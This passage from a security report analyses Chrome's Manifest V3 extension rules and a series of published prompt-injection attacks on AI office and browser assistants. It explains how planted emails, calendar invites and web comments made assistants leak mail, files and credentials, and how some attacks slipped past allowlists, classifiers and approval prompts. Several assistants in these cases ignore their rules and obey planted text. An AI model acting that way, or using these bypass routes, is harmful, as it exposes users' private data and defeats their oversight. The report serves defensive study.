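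Google had planned to release this default at about the same time as Manifest V3, according to *MV3 broad host permissions question*, but the new format launched without it. When Vincent (2023) asked about the plan in *Default host permission grants during installation*, Google said it hadn't decided. The default would have protected private data more than some of the changes Google made, because an extension that people rarely click would rarely have access to the pages they visit.

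### Nearly eight years from plan to removal

The dates below come mostly from Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Google outlines its plans |
| June 2019 | Google publishes its security case for Manifest V3 |
| December 2020 | Manifest V3 becomes available in a beta version of Chrome |
| January 2022 | The store stops accepting new public Manifest V2 extensions |
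| 2023 | Google pauses the planned switch-off, then announces new dates in November |
| June 2024 | Test versions of Chrome start to warn users about Manifest V2 extensions |
| October 2024 | Google starts disabling them in the standard version of Chrome |
| July 2025 | Users can no longer turn them back on |
| August 31, 2026 | Google's date for removing the last of them from the store |

Many developers had to rewrite their extensions, and fewer than 5% of extensions had moved to Manifest V3 before the 2023 pause. Google filled some of the gaps that developers had complained about, and by the time it published *Manifest V2 phase-out begins* (2024), over 85% of actively maintained extensions had moved.

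### What extensions can still do

Content scripts, the parts of an extension that run inside web pages, work much as they did before Manifest V3. Once an extension has access to a page, it can read and change anything there, including what the user types. *Exposing and Addressing Security Vulnerabilities in Browser Text Input Fields* (Nayak, Khandelwal and Fawaz, 2023) argues that this violates least privilege and complete mediation, the principle that a system should check every access. Chrome checks whether an extension may run on a page, but does not check whether it should read the password field.

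Extensions can also still watch network traffic. Manifest V3 removes only their power to hold up a request and decide what happens to it, and Google's *Replace blocking web request listeners* explains that extensions installed by an organisation's policy keep even that power. According to *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret*, an extension with permission to watch requests can read a password as the browser sends it to a website. The declared rules therefore protect people whose honest ad blocker no longer needs to see their traffic, but they do little to stop a dishonest developer who asks for permission to watch it.

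In 2024, the security company SquareX demonstrated the effect of broad page access with a test extension that followed the new rules. The extension needed only a host permission, which grammar checkers also commonly request, to capture video from Google Meet calls (Dark Reading's *Malicious Chrome Extensions Skate Past Google's Updated Security*). SquareX sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious, but other researchers have reached similar conclusions.

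### Converting malicious extensions

In *Work-in-Progress: Manifest V3 Unveiled*, Pantelaios and Kapravelos (2024) tested whether known malware would survive the move to Manifest V3. They converted 517 malicious Manifest V2 extensions with an automatic tool and ran them in a browser. They counted an extension as still working if it loaded and tried to contact a known malicious address.

After the first conversion, 154 extensions (29.8%) still worked. After further changes to how the extensions loaded their files, the number rose to 290 (56.1%). No category of malicious behavior disappeared.

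The initial 70% failure rate may overstate Manifest V3's success, because many of those extensions failed from ordinary compatibility problems. Pantelaios and Kapravelos say that harmless extensions would be just as likely to break, although they didn't test any. Criminals also have a reason to fix profitable extensions that an automatic converter leaves broken. Some malware may have worked without the researchers noticing, because malicious extensions can wait several days before acting or stay inactive on university networks.

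According to the paper's abstract, Manifest V3 also removed 87.8% of the interfaces related to malicious behavior. But the detailed results show that 87.8% is the share of extensions, out of 517, that used eval. That is a good reason to ban eval, but it doesn't mean malicious developers lost 87.8% of the interfaces they relied on.

### A password reader that passed review

In *Experimental Security Analysis of Sensitive Data Access by Browser Extensions*, Nayak, Khandelwal and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested the store's review process. They built an extension that followed the Manifest V3 rules and could read password fields. They submitted it as an assistant with ChatGPT-like functions and requested access to all websites, which is normal for such a tool. The store approved the extension, and the researchers removed it immediately without ever making it available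 to the public.

The extension's package contained all the code it would run, as the rules require, but some of its behavior depended on data it fetched later. Reviewers could inspect all of the code and still not know everything the extension would do.

The extension could read the password on all 7,140 login pages where the researchers found a password field. In the store, 17,300 extensions, or 12.5% of the total, had the permissions needed to read sensitive information on all web pages. The researchers found only 190 that stored the contents of password fields, and some of those were password managers. On closer analysis, they identified 12 with suspicious data flows. They checked these manually and found one that sent usernames and passwords to an outside server, though it disclosed in its privacy information that it collected login details.

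According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *From ********* to EZacces$! Your browser extension could grab your password*, Google told the researchers that limiting the number of malicious extensions in the store is difficult and that it doesn't consider extensions' access to password fields a security flaw. Chrome has a sensible reason to allow this access, since password managers need to read and fill in these fields. But a grammar checker doesn't, and Chrome has no separate permission for password fields. Nayak and colleagues suggest that Chrome should warn users when an extension reads a password field, and they wrote a software library that websites can use to hide what people type from extensions.

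### Malware that poses as an AI tool

Malicious developers have also adapted to people's interest in AI. For *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, researchers at Palo Alto Networks examined 5,551 extensions with AI-related words in their names or descriptions, all released between January and mid-September 2025. They found 154 malicious extensions that nobody had reported and added 187 from earlier reports. Of these 341 extensions, 29 posed as generative AI tools.

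One of these, Supersonic AI, offered to summarise emails and write replies in Gmail and Outlook. When the user asked for a reply, it sent the entire email thread to an outside server. It also uploaded emails that the user had only opened, including one with a LinkedIn verification code. Only 26 people had installed it, but a reviewer would have trouble telling it from a legitimate email assistant, which may also send messages to its maker's server.

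Another extension pretended to be the Chinese AI service DeepSeek. Its first two versions were clean, and a later update added the malicious behavior. The ban on remote code forces such updates through the store, where reviewers have a chance to catch them, but they evidently missed this one. A third extension sent people's questions for the AI search engine Perplexity through another server first. Users still got their answers, so they had little reason to suspect anything.

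These cases show that malware survives under the new rules, but not how much the rules have reduced it. To measure that, researchers would have to compare similar samples from before and after the change and account for Google's improvements to its reviews. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### The effect on ad blockers

The most controversial part of Manifest V3 was the change to ad blocking. Koldaev's *Manifest V3* (January 2019) relayed developers' complaint that the proposed limit of 30,000 rules was too low to reproduce what their ad blockers already did. Google later raised the limit, and an extension can now include up to 330,000 fixed rules and add another 30,000 while running.

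*Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), from Goethe University Frankfurt, is the best measurement of how Manifest V3 affected ad blockers. It compared the Manifest V2 and V3 versions of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin on 114 websites with ads. On average, the V3 versions blocked 0.04 fewer ads and 1.62 more trackers per site, and neither difference was statistically significant. The V3 version of Stands blocked about six more trackers than the V2 version. The most visible drawback was a cosmetic one, the empty spaces left where ads had been. Only the V3 version left them in 14 of 100 comparisons, and only the V2 version did in two.

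This is good news for people who use an ad blocker with its default settings, but it may not apply to people who change those settings, which the study didn't test. The study also excluded websites that try to defeat ad blockers, where being able to inspect each request and respond quickly should matter most. It didn't cover video ads or the burden on developers of rewriting their software.

### Whether security justified the limits

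Google argued on security grounds that a content blocker shouldn't have to see people's emails and photos to block ads. It reported on the Chromium Blog that 42% of malicious extensions since January 2018 had used the Web Request interface. Google didn't want to keep this old interface alongside the new one because, in its experience, developers given a choice between capability and security nearly always choose capability. The old interface also slowed the browser down.

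Ghostery (2019), which makes privacy software, replied that the change would reduce privacy for people who rely on extensions to stop tracking. Apple's Safari had a similar system of declared rules, but it also blocked most tracking cookies by default, while Chrome had no built-in tracking protection at the time. Google earns money from advertising, so it had a financial interest in the outcome. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe the change as a political decision in technical form, because it settled without public debate what people may block. Firefox kept the old interface, so users who want it can switch browsers.

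The case for banning remote code is strong, and the case for ending live blocking is much weaker. Reviewers can't check code they never receive, and 454 of the 517 malicious extensions in the conversion study used eval. Only 35 (6.8%) used the blocking version of Web Request. Google's 42% figure comes from a different sample and doesn't separate blocking requests from watching them, which Manifest V3 still allows. Declared rules do protect people if an attacker takes over a legitimate ad blocker, provided that the ad blocker has also given up its access to pages.

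As a compromise, Koldaev suggested letting extensions supply small filtering programs that run inside the browser under strict time and resource limits. If those programs had also been unable to send data out, they could have inspected requests without exposing anyone's email. CaMeL uses much the same idea when it gives a stranger's message to a model that has no tools.

### Instructions that arrive after review

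The main security idea in Manifest V3 is that an extension should run only code that Google has reviewed. This works fairly well because browsers can distinguish code from data. Chrome allows an extension to download a list of prices, for example, but blocks it from running the list as a program.

Chrome can't apply the same rule to an AI assistant, which may act on any text it reads. The comment that hijacked Comet was ordinary text on a web page, and no reviewer could have seen it in advance. The Wisconsin extension had to be designed to let later data direct it, but an assistant always works this way. A strict ban on instructions that arrive after the user's request would resemble CaMeL's fixed plans, which can't handle tasks such as "do what Alice's email says."

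Assistants also make many of their decisions outside the package that Google reviews. An extension can include all its code in the package while a model on the maker's servers determines what to click. Manifest V3 allows this because it treats the model's output as data. Even if reviewers could examine the model, they couldn't predict its response to every page.

The new rules don't apply to an assistant built into the browser, such as Gemini in Chrome. For an assistant that is an extension, they mainly guard against a dishonest developer, not prompt injection.

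### What assistants could borrow

The most useful idea for assistants is to have the browser enforce rules set in advance. Before an assistant opens any page, its software could give the browser a list of sites that may receive data during the task. The browser would then block data from going to any other site, regardless of what the model read afterward. Chrome's origin sets are a version of this, though Chrome relies on a model to choose the sites.

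Declared rules also let software have the browser act on data that the software never sees. An ad blocker, for example, can have Chrome block a request without seeing it. Similarly, an assistant could have the browser enter the user's home address in an order form without reading the address. Chrome already fills in saved passwords this way. The method would also suit card numbers and other form details that the model doesn't need, as long as the browser checks which site will receive them and hides the completed fields from the assistant.

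Such rules have to be written before the work starts, which is harder for an assistant than for an ad blocker because an assistant's task can change partway through. Rules about where data may go should therefore work better for assistants than rules that fix every step.

Google's process for reviewing extension updates is also a useful model. If an update makes only safe changes to an extension's fixed blocking rules, Google approves it within minutes. Other updates go through the normal review. Progent already treats changes to an assistant's permissions much the same way.

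Chrome's history suggests that optional limits won't be enough. Chrome had long offered extension developers narrower permissions such as activeTab, but most still chose broad access. Assistant makers face the same temptation, because a product with more access can do more. It would also be easier to set limits now, before people and companies build their work around broad access, than to remove that access later, which took Google eight years with extensions.

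Whoever writes those limits will have a lot of power over competitors. Gamba and colleagues point out that the Model Context Protocol now belongs to an industry foundation whose governing board consists of platform providers and has no formal place for users' organisations. Browser makers have a similar conflict of interest if they restrict other companies' assistants while exempting their own. An independent body could reduce that conflict by testing built-in assistants and extensions against the same rules.

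## Whether narrower access would have stopped the documented data thefts

Researchers have published working attacks on most of the well-known assistants, so each kind of restriction can be checked against real products. In nearly every case, the assistant was authorized to read the data it leaked. Limiting assistants to the sites a task needed would have stopped several of the browser attacks but none of the attacks on office assistants. Blocking the channels through which data left would have stopped most of the office attacks, although two of them got past a block that was already in place.

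All of these attacks were demonstrations, and no victims are publicly known. Most of the discoverers, including Varonis, Zenity and LayerX, sell security products, which gives them a commercial reason to pick alarming examples. A patch from the product's maker is good evidence that a flaw was real, but some of the browser cases rest mainly on the discoverer's own account.

### Attacks on office assistants

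In the oldest of these cases, from August 2024, the AI security company PromptArmor showed that Slack AI, which answers questions from a workplace's Slack messages, could leak a secret from a private channel. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace, posted the planted text in a public channel. When the victim asked Slack AI for an access key they had stored, the answer included a link with the key in its address, and clicking the link sent the key to the attacker.

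Slack first replied that messages in public channels are meant to be searchable by every member. It then released a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Narrower access wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the victim had asked for the same key the attacker wanted.

In 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the planted text arrived in an email that the victim didn't have to open. When the victim asked about a subject the email mentioned, such as staff leave, Copilot retrieved the email as a source and then sent the attacker information from its earlier chats with the victim. Trail of Bits notes that chat history isn't necessarily sensitive, but an office assistant's chats may repeat anything it has found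 in the user's mail and files.

The data left through an image that loaded automatically. Microsoft already had a content security policy, which lists the servers from which a web page may load images and other material. But *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the list allowed a Microsoft Teams service that forwards requests to other servers, and the attack used this service to get the data out. The email had also evaded Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions and its link filter. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything.

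In a Google Workspace case, the data left by a less obvious route. In January 2026, the security company Miggo reported an attack that used text planted in the description of a calendar invitation. When the invited person asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event. The attacker could read that event under many companies' calendar settings. Google confirmed and fixed the flaw.

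Gemini needed the calendar to answer the question, and the data never left the calendar. Restricting Gemini to Google Calendar would therefore not have stopped the theft, and neither would banning outside images and links. A confirmation prompt before Gemini created the event could have stopped it, if the prompt showed the event's text.

### When the attacker writes the request

Two attacks on Copilot didn't require it to read a hostile page or email. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version, through a link to Microsoft's own site. Copilot accepts a question as part of a web address, so it ran text that an attacker had put in the link as though the user had typed it.

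The attacker could learn the user's name and location, find out which files the user had opened that day, and get a summary of the user's last conversation. The data left when Copilot opened addresses on the attacker's server, and the attacker could request more through the server's replies. Copilot's check for private data in outgoing requests covered only the first request. Closing the chat didn't end the attack. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026. The attack didn't affect customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

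Five months later, however, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described the same way into Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search. One click on a Microsoft link could make Copilot search the victim's mail, calendar and files and send what it found to an attacker. The attacker could get salary records and login codes if the victim had access to them. Varonis was surprised that the technique still worked in a product with additional safeguards.

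As in EchoLeak, the attack sent the data out in the address of an image. Microsoft had a filter to make such images harmless, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer, when the browser had already requested the image. The content security policy would have blocked a request to the attacker's own server, but it allowed requests to Bing, and a Bing image service would fetch an address the attacker had chosen. Microsoft patched the flaw and, according to The Next Web, rated it critical.

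EchoLeak and SearchLeak came about a year apart, and each sent data out through a Microsoft service that Microsoft's own policy allowed. Salesforce made a similar mistake by leaving an expired domain on its approved list. Approving a server gives little protection if that server will contact any other server on request, and Varonis advises companies to check their lists for servers that do this.

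Reprompt and SearchLeak are also a problem for the capability systems. CaMeL and Progent treat the user's request as trusted and anything the assistant reads afterward as untrusted. In both attacks, the attacker wrote the request, so a system that derived permissions from it would have granted the access the theft needed. Varonis recommends treating text from a link as untrusted input. A capability system could do this by showing the user the text and waiting for approval before deriving any permissions. PAuth already requires the user to sign the request, which would have helped anyone who read it before signing.

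### Attacks on browser assistants

PleaseFix is Zenity's name for a group of attacks on Comet, Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge. Zenity (2026) announced the first of them, on Comet, in March. It presented the wider set at the Black Hat security conference in August.

#### Comet and local files

The planted text in the Comet attack was in a calendar invitation. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how an attacker could steal the contents of files on a user's computer when the user asked Comet to accept the meeting. A browser can display local files, and the assistant still had that ability. Comet sent the data out by including it in the address of an ordinary page load. In one version, Comet displayed a warning after it had sent the data, and in another it displayed none.

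Zenity reported the problem in October 2025, and Perplexity classified it as critical. Perplexity then blocked the assistant's access to local files in the browser's code, so the model no longer decided whether to open them. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a maker removing access.

Even this block took several attempts. Zenity found a way around it, and Perplexity released a second fix in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*. Zenity confirmed that month that the published attack no longer worked. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports two ways around the block in total, and both used a form of file address that the block didn't recognise.

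The same kind of invitation could lead Comet to the user's passwords if the 1Password extension was unlocked. 1Password added optional settings to turn off automatic sign-in and to ask before filling in a password, and Perplexity lets users block its assistant from chosen sites. These protections are often off until the user turns them on, according to Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser*.

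#### Claude in Chrome and Atlas

The attack on Claude in Chrome began with an email containing planted text. If the user asked for a summary of recent messages, that text could get Claude to run the attacker's code inside the logged-in Gmail page. The code copied the inbox to an outside server. Zenity also demonstrated sharing the victim's whole Google Drive with another account and using login codes from the mailbox to take over Slack and X accounts.

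Zenity says this worked even in the mode in which Claude asks before acting. Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension* reports that Zenity's researchers had called that mode a "soft guardrail" in earlier tests, after Claude visited Wikipedia, which wasn't in the plan the user had approved.

Anthropic received the reports in December 2025 and January 2026 and classified them as "informative". In August, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described the findings on both Claude and Atlas as unpatched. Since January, Anthropic has released several models that are more resistant to such attacks, so the same email might now fail. An attacker whose email succeeded could still use Claude's ability to run code in a page.

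Zenity's attack on Atlas began with a comment on X. The user had asked for something routine, such as signing up for a newsletter mentioned in a post, but Atlas read the user's WhatsApp contacts and sent them phishing messages. In a second demonstration, Atlas changed the delivery address on the user's Amazon account. OpenAI had prevented Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, so Atlas got Amazon's assistant to place the order. A restriction on spending money by any route would have been better than a restriction on one button.

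OpenAI acknowledged the report in January 2026 and has since retired Atlas. According to SecurityWeek, there was no easy patch because the attack used functions an agentic browser is built to perform, reading pages and acting on logged-in sites. *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026) likewise calls the broad access behind these attacks "design choices, not vulnerabilities". Bargury is technology chief at Zenity, which sells controls for AI agents, but the evidence supports him on this point.

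Two more groups of PleaseFix attacks reached places people may not think of as part of the web. In one, assistants used developer tools and databases running on the victim's own computer. Gemini and Edge had blocks against this, but Zenity got past both. In the other, the planted text was in the browsing history, which the assistants trusted as a record of what the user had done. Edge leaked the victim's private browsing history, and Atlas gave the attacker access to a private GitHub repository. A list of approved websites wouldn't flag the browser's own history as a source of hostile text.

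#### BioShocking

In BioShocking, published in June 2026, LayerX tested Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and the Claude extension with a page presented as a puzzle. All six set aside their usual rules for the game, copied login credentials from a GitHub repository and gave them to the page. The credentials were in a harmless text file made for the test.

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma didn't reply. Anthropic attempted a fix, but LayerX says it failed. LayerX doesn't describe what OpenAI changed, so it's unclear whether the fix reduced Atlas's access or only made the model harder to fool.

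LayerX argues that a prompt before copying from GitHub would have stopped the theft, and that an assistant playing a game has no reason to open a private repository. The second argument is better because it applies to any game, however convincing, and software can block such access without asking the user.

### BragJack: an extension that gives the orders

BragJack is a different kind of attack because the attacker doesn't need to fool a model. The security company Forever Security showed that a malicious extension could take control of AI features in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and the Claude extension. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that each product has a component inside the browser that accepts commands from one trusted web page belonging to the product's maker. The extension took over that page and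 sent its own commands.

The attack needed only two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to declare network rules under Manifest V3. An extension that is allowed to change a page from which an assistant takes instructions can use the assistant's capabilities, including some that Chrome would never grant to an extension.

The researchers attacked all five products with the same idea, so comparing them is useful. The results depended on what each maker had built into its product.

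| Product | What the extension could do |
|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Read local files, use the camera and microphone, take screenshots |
| Comet | Read local files and browsing history, take screenshots, control the agent |
| Edge, Opera Neon, Claude in Chrome | Control the agent |

An attacker who took over Edge's assistant couldn't read local files or turn on the camera, because the hijacked part of the browser couldn't do those things. Carlini and colleagues found the same benefit in extensions with narrow permissions. But the benefit is limited, because an attacker who controls the agent can still use any site where the user is logged in.

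Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge in July. The public catalogue of security flaws has entries for both. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude come from Forever Security's own account, although the company says all five makers paid it a reward.

A related case from July also involved Claude's extension. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) describes how another extension could make Claude read mail or fetch files from Google Drive by sending requests that appeared to come from the user. Anthropic closed the reports as resolved, but the researchers say its fix addressed only some of the symptoms.

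### Five restrictions against ten attacks

The table shows how each restriction would have affected the attacks as published if it had worked as designed. This means that site and app permissions cover only what the task needs, and that users read each approval prompt and refuse anything odd. Capability checks take the request as the assistant received it, even if an attacker wrote it. A closed outbound route blocks images, links, page loads and scripts from contacting servers that the maker or user hasn't approved, but doesn't block a site's ordinary functions, such as sending a message.

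"Unclear" means that the answer depends on details of the product or the restriction that nobody has published.

| Attack | Site or app permission | User approval | Origin limits | Capability checks | Closed outbound route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes |
| EchoLeak | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Gemini and Google Calendar | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
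| Reprompt | No | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| SearchLeak | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes |
| PleaseFix: local files in Comet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PleaseFix: Gmail in Claude | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| PleaseFix: WhatsApp in Atlas | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| BioShocking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| BragJack | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | No |

Site permissions would not have stopped the five office attacks because each stayed within an app that the user had to let the assistant use. They work better in browsers, where accepting a meeting doesn't require access to local files and solving a puzzle doesn't require access to GitHub. But these three "yes" marks are correct only if the user grants permissions separately for each task. A programmer who had permanently allowed the assistant to use GitHub would have had no protection from BioShocking.

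User approval has the most uncertain results. In EchoLeak, there was nothing to approve because the browser loaded the image automatically. In the attack on Claude, approval mode was on but failed. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* likewise concludes that approval prompts didn't reliably stop every PleaseFix attack. For Reprompt and SearchLeak, an approval prompt that displayed the text from the link might have worked, although users can easily approve long encoded text without checking it.

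Origin limits would have blocked the browser attacks that moved text between sites. Their effect on EchoLeak and SearchLeak depends on whether Microsoft would have treated Teams and Bing as separate sites from Copilot. Under a strict rule, they would have been separate, but Microsoft's existing policy trusted both. In the Claude case, the attacker's code ran inside the Gmail page, so a check on what the assistant types into pages might have missed the theft.

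Used together, capability checks and closed outbound routes would have stopped all nine attacks other than BragJack. No other pair in the table would have done so. Capability checks miss data that leaves in the text of an answer and requests that the attacker wrote, while closed routes miss theft through a site's normal functions, such as a calendar event or a WhatsApp message.

That result makes both restrictions look more effective than they are. The researchers designed their attacks around the defences that existed at the time, and an attacker facing new ones would try something else. The "yes" marks for a closed route are also correct only if the list has no gaps, and Microsoft twice failed to produce such a list. Still, the two restrictions fail for unrelated reasons, so an attacker would have to defeat both at once.

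BragJack gets no "yes" marks because the attacker's extension replaces the maker's trusted page. Checks on the maker's servers are then useless, and the extension can send data out itself. Protection has to come from keeping extensions away from the trusted page and limiting what the built-in part of the assistant can do. A prompt that the browser itself draws might also help, if the extension can't answer it.

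### How much of the access was legitimate

In the nine prompt injection cases, the assistant used access that its maker had intended it to have. No attacker had to extend that access beyond what the user could read. Zenity Labs says Comet "operates within its intended capabilities" in the attack on local files, and Slack took much the same view in its first response to PromptArmor.

The more useful comparison is with what the user's task needed:

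- In three cases, the task needed at least some of the stolen data. The Slack user asked for the key, the Gemini user asked about the calendar, and the Claude user asked for a summary of recent mail. Narrower access could have saved Claude's user the older messages, but not the recent ones.
- In four cases, the task didn't need the data at all. An answer about staff leave doesn't call for unrelated earlier chats, and the local files, WhatsApp contacts and GitHub credentials had nothing to do with what the user had asked for.
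- In Reprompt and SearchLeak, the user had no task. They had only clicked a link.

Least privilege would therefore have prevented roughly half of these thefts and reduced one more. That is a substantial benefit, but these cases are far from a random sample. Researchers look for striking attacks, and an assistant that opens someone's password vault while accepting a meeting is more striking than one that leaks part of the email it was asked to summarise.

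### Fixes that closed one route

The published accounts don't describe most of the repairs in enough detail for an exact count. Microsoft, Google and Slack announced fixes for the flaws in their office assistants, but none announced that its assistant would read less. Copilot can still search everything its user can open, as a search tool has to. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) advises customers' security teams to limit which data stores Copilot can reach.

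Perplexity's block on local files is the only fix in the nine cases that clearly removed access for every user. The 1Password and Comet settings remove some access, but only for people who find them. In the other browser cases, the maker either didn't fix the problem or didn't explain the fix.

Makers have good reasons to start by closing the attack route: it is quicker, customers don't lose anything, and it stops the attack that is about to become public. But the assistant's access remains for the next attack. Microsoft patched Reprompt in one version of Copilot, and the same route worked in another. After Perplexity had dealt with Brave's first attack on Comet, Chaikin and Sahib found within two months that text hidden in a screenshot could also steer the browser.

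Removing access does not guarantee protection either, since there were two ways around Perplexity's file block. Perplexity now has to find every way of writing a file's address, which is tedious but finite, while a maker that leaves the access in place has to recognise every text that might persuade a model to misuse it.

### What real attackers have done

There is little public evidence that anyone has used prompt injection to steal data from a browser or office assistant. WinBuzzer found no sign that attackers were exploiting SearchLeak when Varonis published it, PointGuard AI says the PleaseFix research didn't confirm widespread exploitation, and The Hacker News says nobody has seen BragJack used in a real attack.

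Real attackers do plant instructions for purposes other than data theft. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling assistants to remember them and recommend them later. Like Reprompt, the buttons used links that fill in the user's request. The companies wanted sales rather than private data, but they showed that ordinary businesses can use the technique at scale.

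In a case closer to theft, also in February, someone used a stolen publishing key to release an unauthorised version of Cline, a programming assistant. Days earlier, the researcher Adnan Khan had described how a prompt injection could expose Cline's publishing keys. The attacker got into a company's release process rather than a user's mailbox, but the main weakness was again an assistant that read strangers' text while it had access to something valuable.

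Malicious extensions, in contrast, have harmed many people, including users of the hijacked Cyberhaven extension. BragJack may be the most realistic of the ten attacks because it starts with a malicious extension in the victim's browser, and criminals already regularly get such extensions into browsers.

The lack of known victims is only weak reassurance about prompt injection. A victim of EchoLeak would have asked a routine question and seen a normal answer. Varonis says monitoring software on the user's computer can't identify what data Reprompt is taking, because the instructions come later from the attacker's server. A company that later found its documents in a competitor's hands would have little reason to suspect its assistant. On the other hand, criminals may not need prompt injection yet, since fake login pages and stolen passwords still work.

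### Incident data that would settle it

Lists of AI incidents can't currently be used to answer this question, because some of them don't separate demonstrations from attacks. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, uses AI to classify news reports. OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026) labels the harm as "direct and realized", although LayerX had stolen only its own test file. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) similarly describes the PleaseFix research as causing significant harm to users. Counting these entries would make data thefts seem common, even though most of the entries describe security research.

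The assistants' makers have much better data. Their servers process what the assistants read and do, so after learning of an attack like SearchLeak, the makers can search their logs for earlier uses of it. Salesforce's statement about Slack AI suggests that it did look. Because "no evidence" could mean either a thorough search or no search, a useful report would give the period searched and the number of accounts affected, even if that number is zero.

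For each confirmed theft, investigators would need to record the user's request, everything the assistant could read at the time, and what it sent. They could then work out whether limiting access to the task would have prevented the loss, as the table does for demonstrations. They should also record which restrictions were switched on, since a theft that succeeds despite an approval prompt is much more informative than one without a prompt.

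To compare products with broad and narrow access, researchers need data on attempted thefts as well as successful ones. Makers could provide it by publishing how often assistants encounter planted instructions in ordinary use and how often they follow them. Researchers would have to allow for differences between users, because people who choose a setting like Lockdown Mode are probably more careful, and more attractive to attackers, than those who don't. A company could avoid this problem by giving narrower access to randomly chosen departments first and comparing them with the others before extending it to everyone.

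Outsiders could also gather some evidence without the makers' help. They could set up mailboxes and files containing fake passwords that raise an alarm when anyone tries them, then let assistants work there on ordinary mail and web pages. An alarm would reveal a theft that neither the user nor the assistant's maker had noticed. But if real attacks are rare, the study would need very many accounts to find any, and the absence of alarms in a few hundred would mean little.

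## Whether users can judge permission requests

User approval had the most uncertain results against the published attacks because it depends on how people respond to prompts. Most people pay little attention to permission warnings on phones, and approval prompts for AI agents don't seem to work much better. Some agents can also press the approval button themselves.

### Warnings on phones and in browsers

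Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied the screen that Android then showed before installing an app. The screen listed what the app could access, and the user had to accept everything or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones.

In the survey, 17.5% of people said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory, four of 24 people looked, ten knew about the permission list but ignored it, and ten had never noticed it. These counts exclude one person who had never installed an app without help. The laboratory group was small, but the similar result is reassuring because people often exaggerate their caution in surveys.

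Only eight of 302 people correctly answered all three questions about what Android permissions allow. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers included at least one correct option. Bad wording also caused mistakes. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls.

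About 90% of apps triggered a warning, and three of the laboratory participants said they used to read the warnings but had stopped. Still, a fifth of the participants could describe canceling an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues hoped that this careful minority could warn everyone else through app reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read. Reviews can help against a bad app because it is available to everyone, but they can't warn a user about a planted email that only that user has received.

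Users don't seem to have become more attentive. In a study four years later, cited in *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (2020), 13% of participants opened the permissions. Android eventually dropped the installation screen and began asking users for permission when an app requests sensitive data, according to *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021).

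Users have similar trouble judging the permissions of browser extensions. Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions*, surveyed 353 people about what extensions can do. Respondents mostly knew the useful features of their extensions, but not what else the same permissions allowed. They trusted the developers and did little to protect their data. Of the 50 most downloaded Firefox extensions, 47 requested access to data on all websites, so the permission warning was little help in choosing between them.

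These warnings mostly appeared before the software had done anything. An assistant can ask in the middle of a task and name the exact action, which should make the request easier to judge.

### Approval rates for agent prompts

The best published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because if 97% of the requested actions were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them.

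Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers is more informative because it counted only clearly dangerous commands. The testers refused 13.6% of these overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the loss of attention from repeatedly answering the same kind of question. Part of the drop could also arise because people who click through prompts quickly may reach 50 of them sooner.

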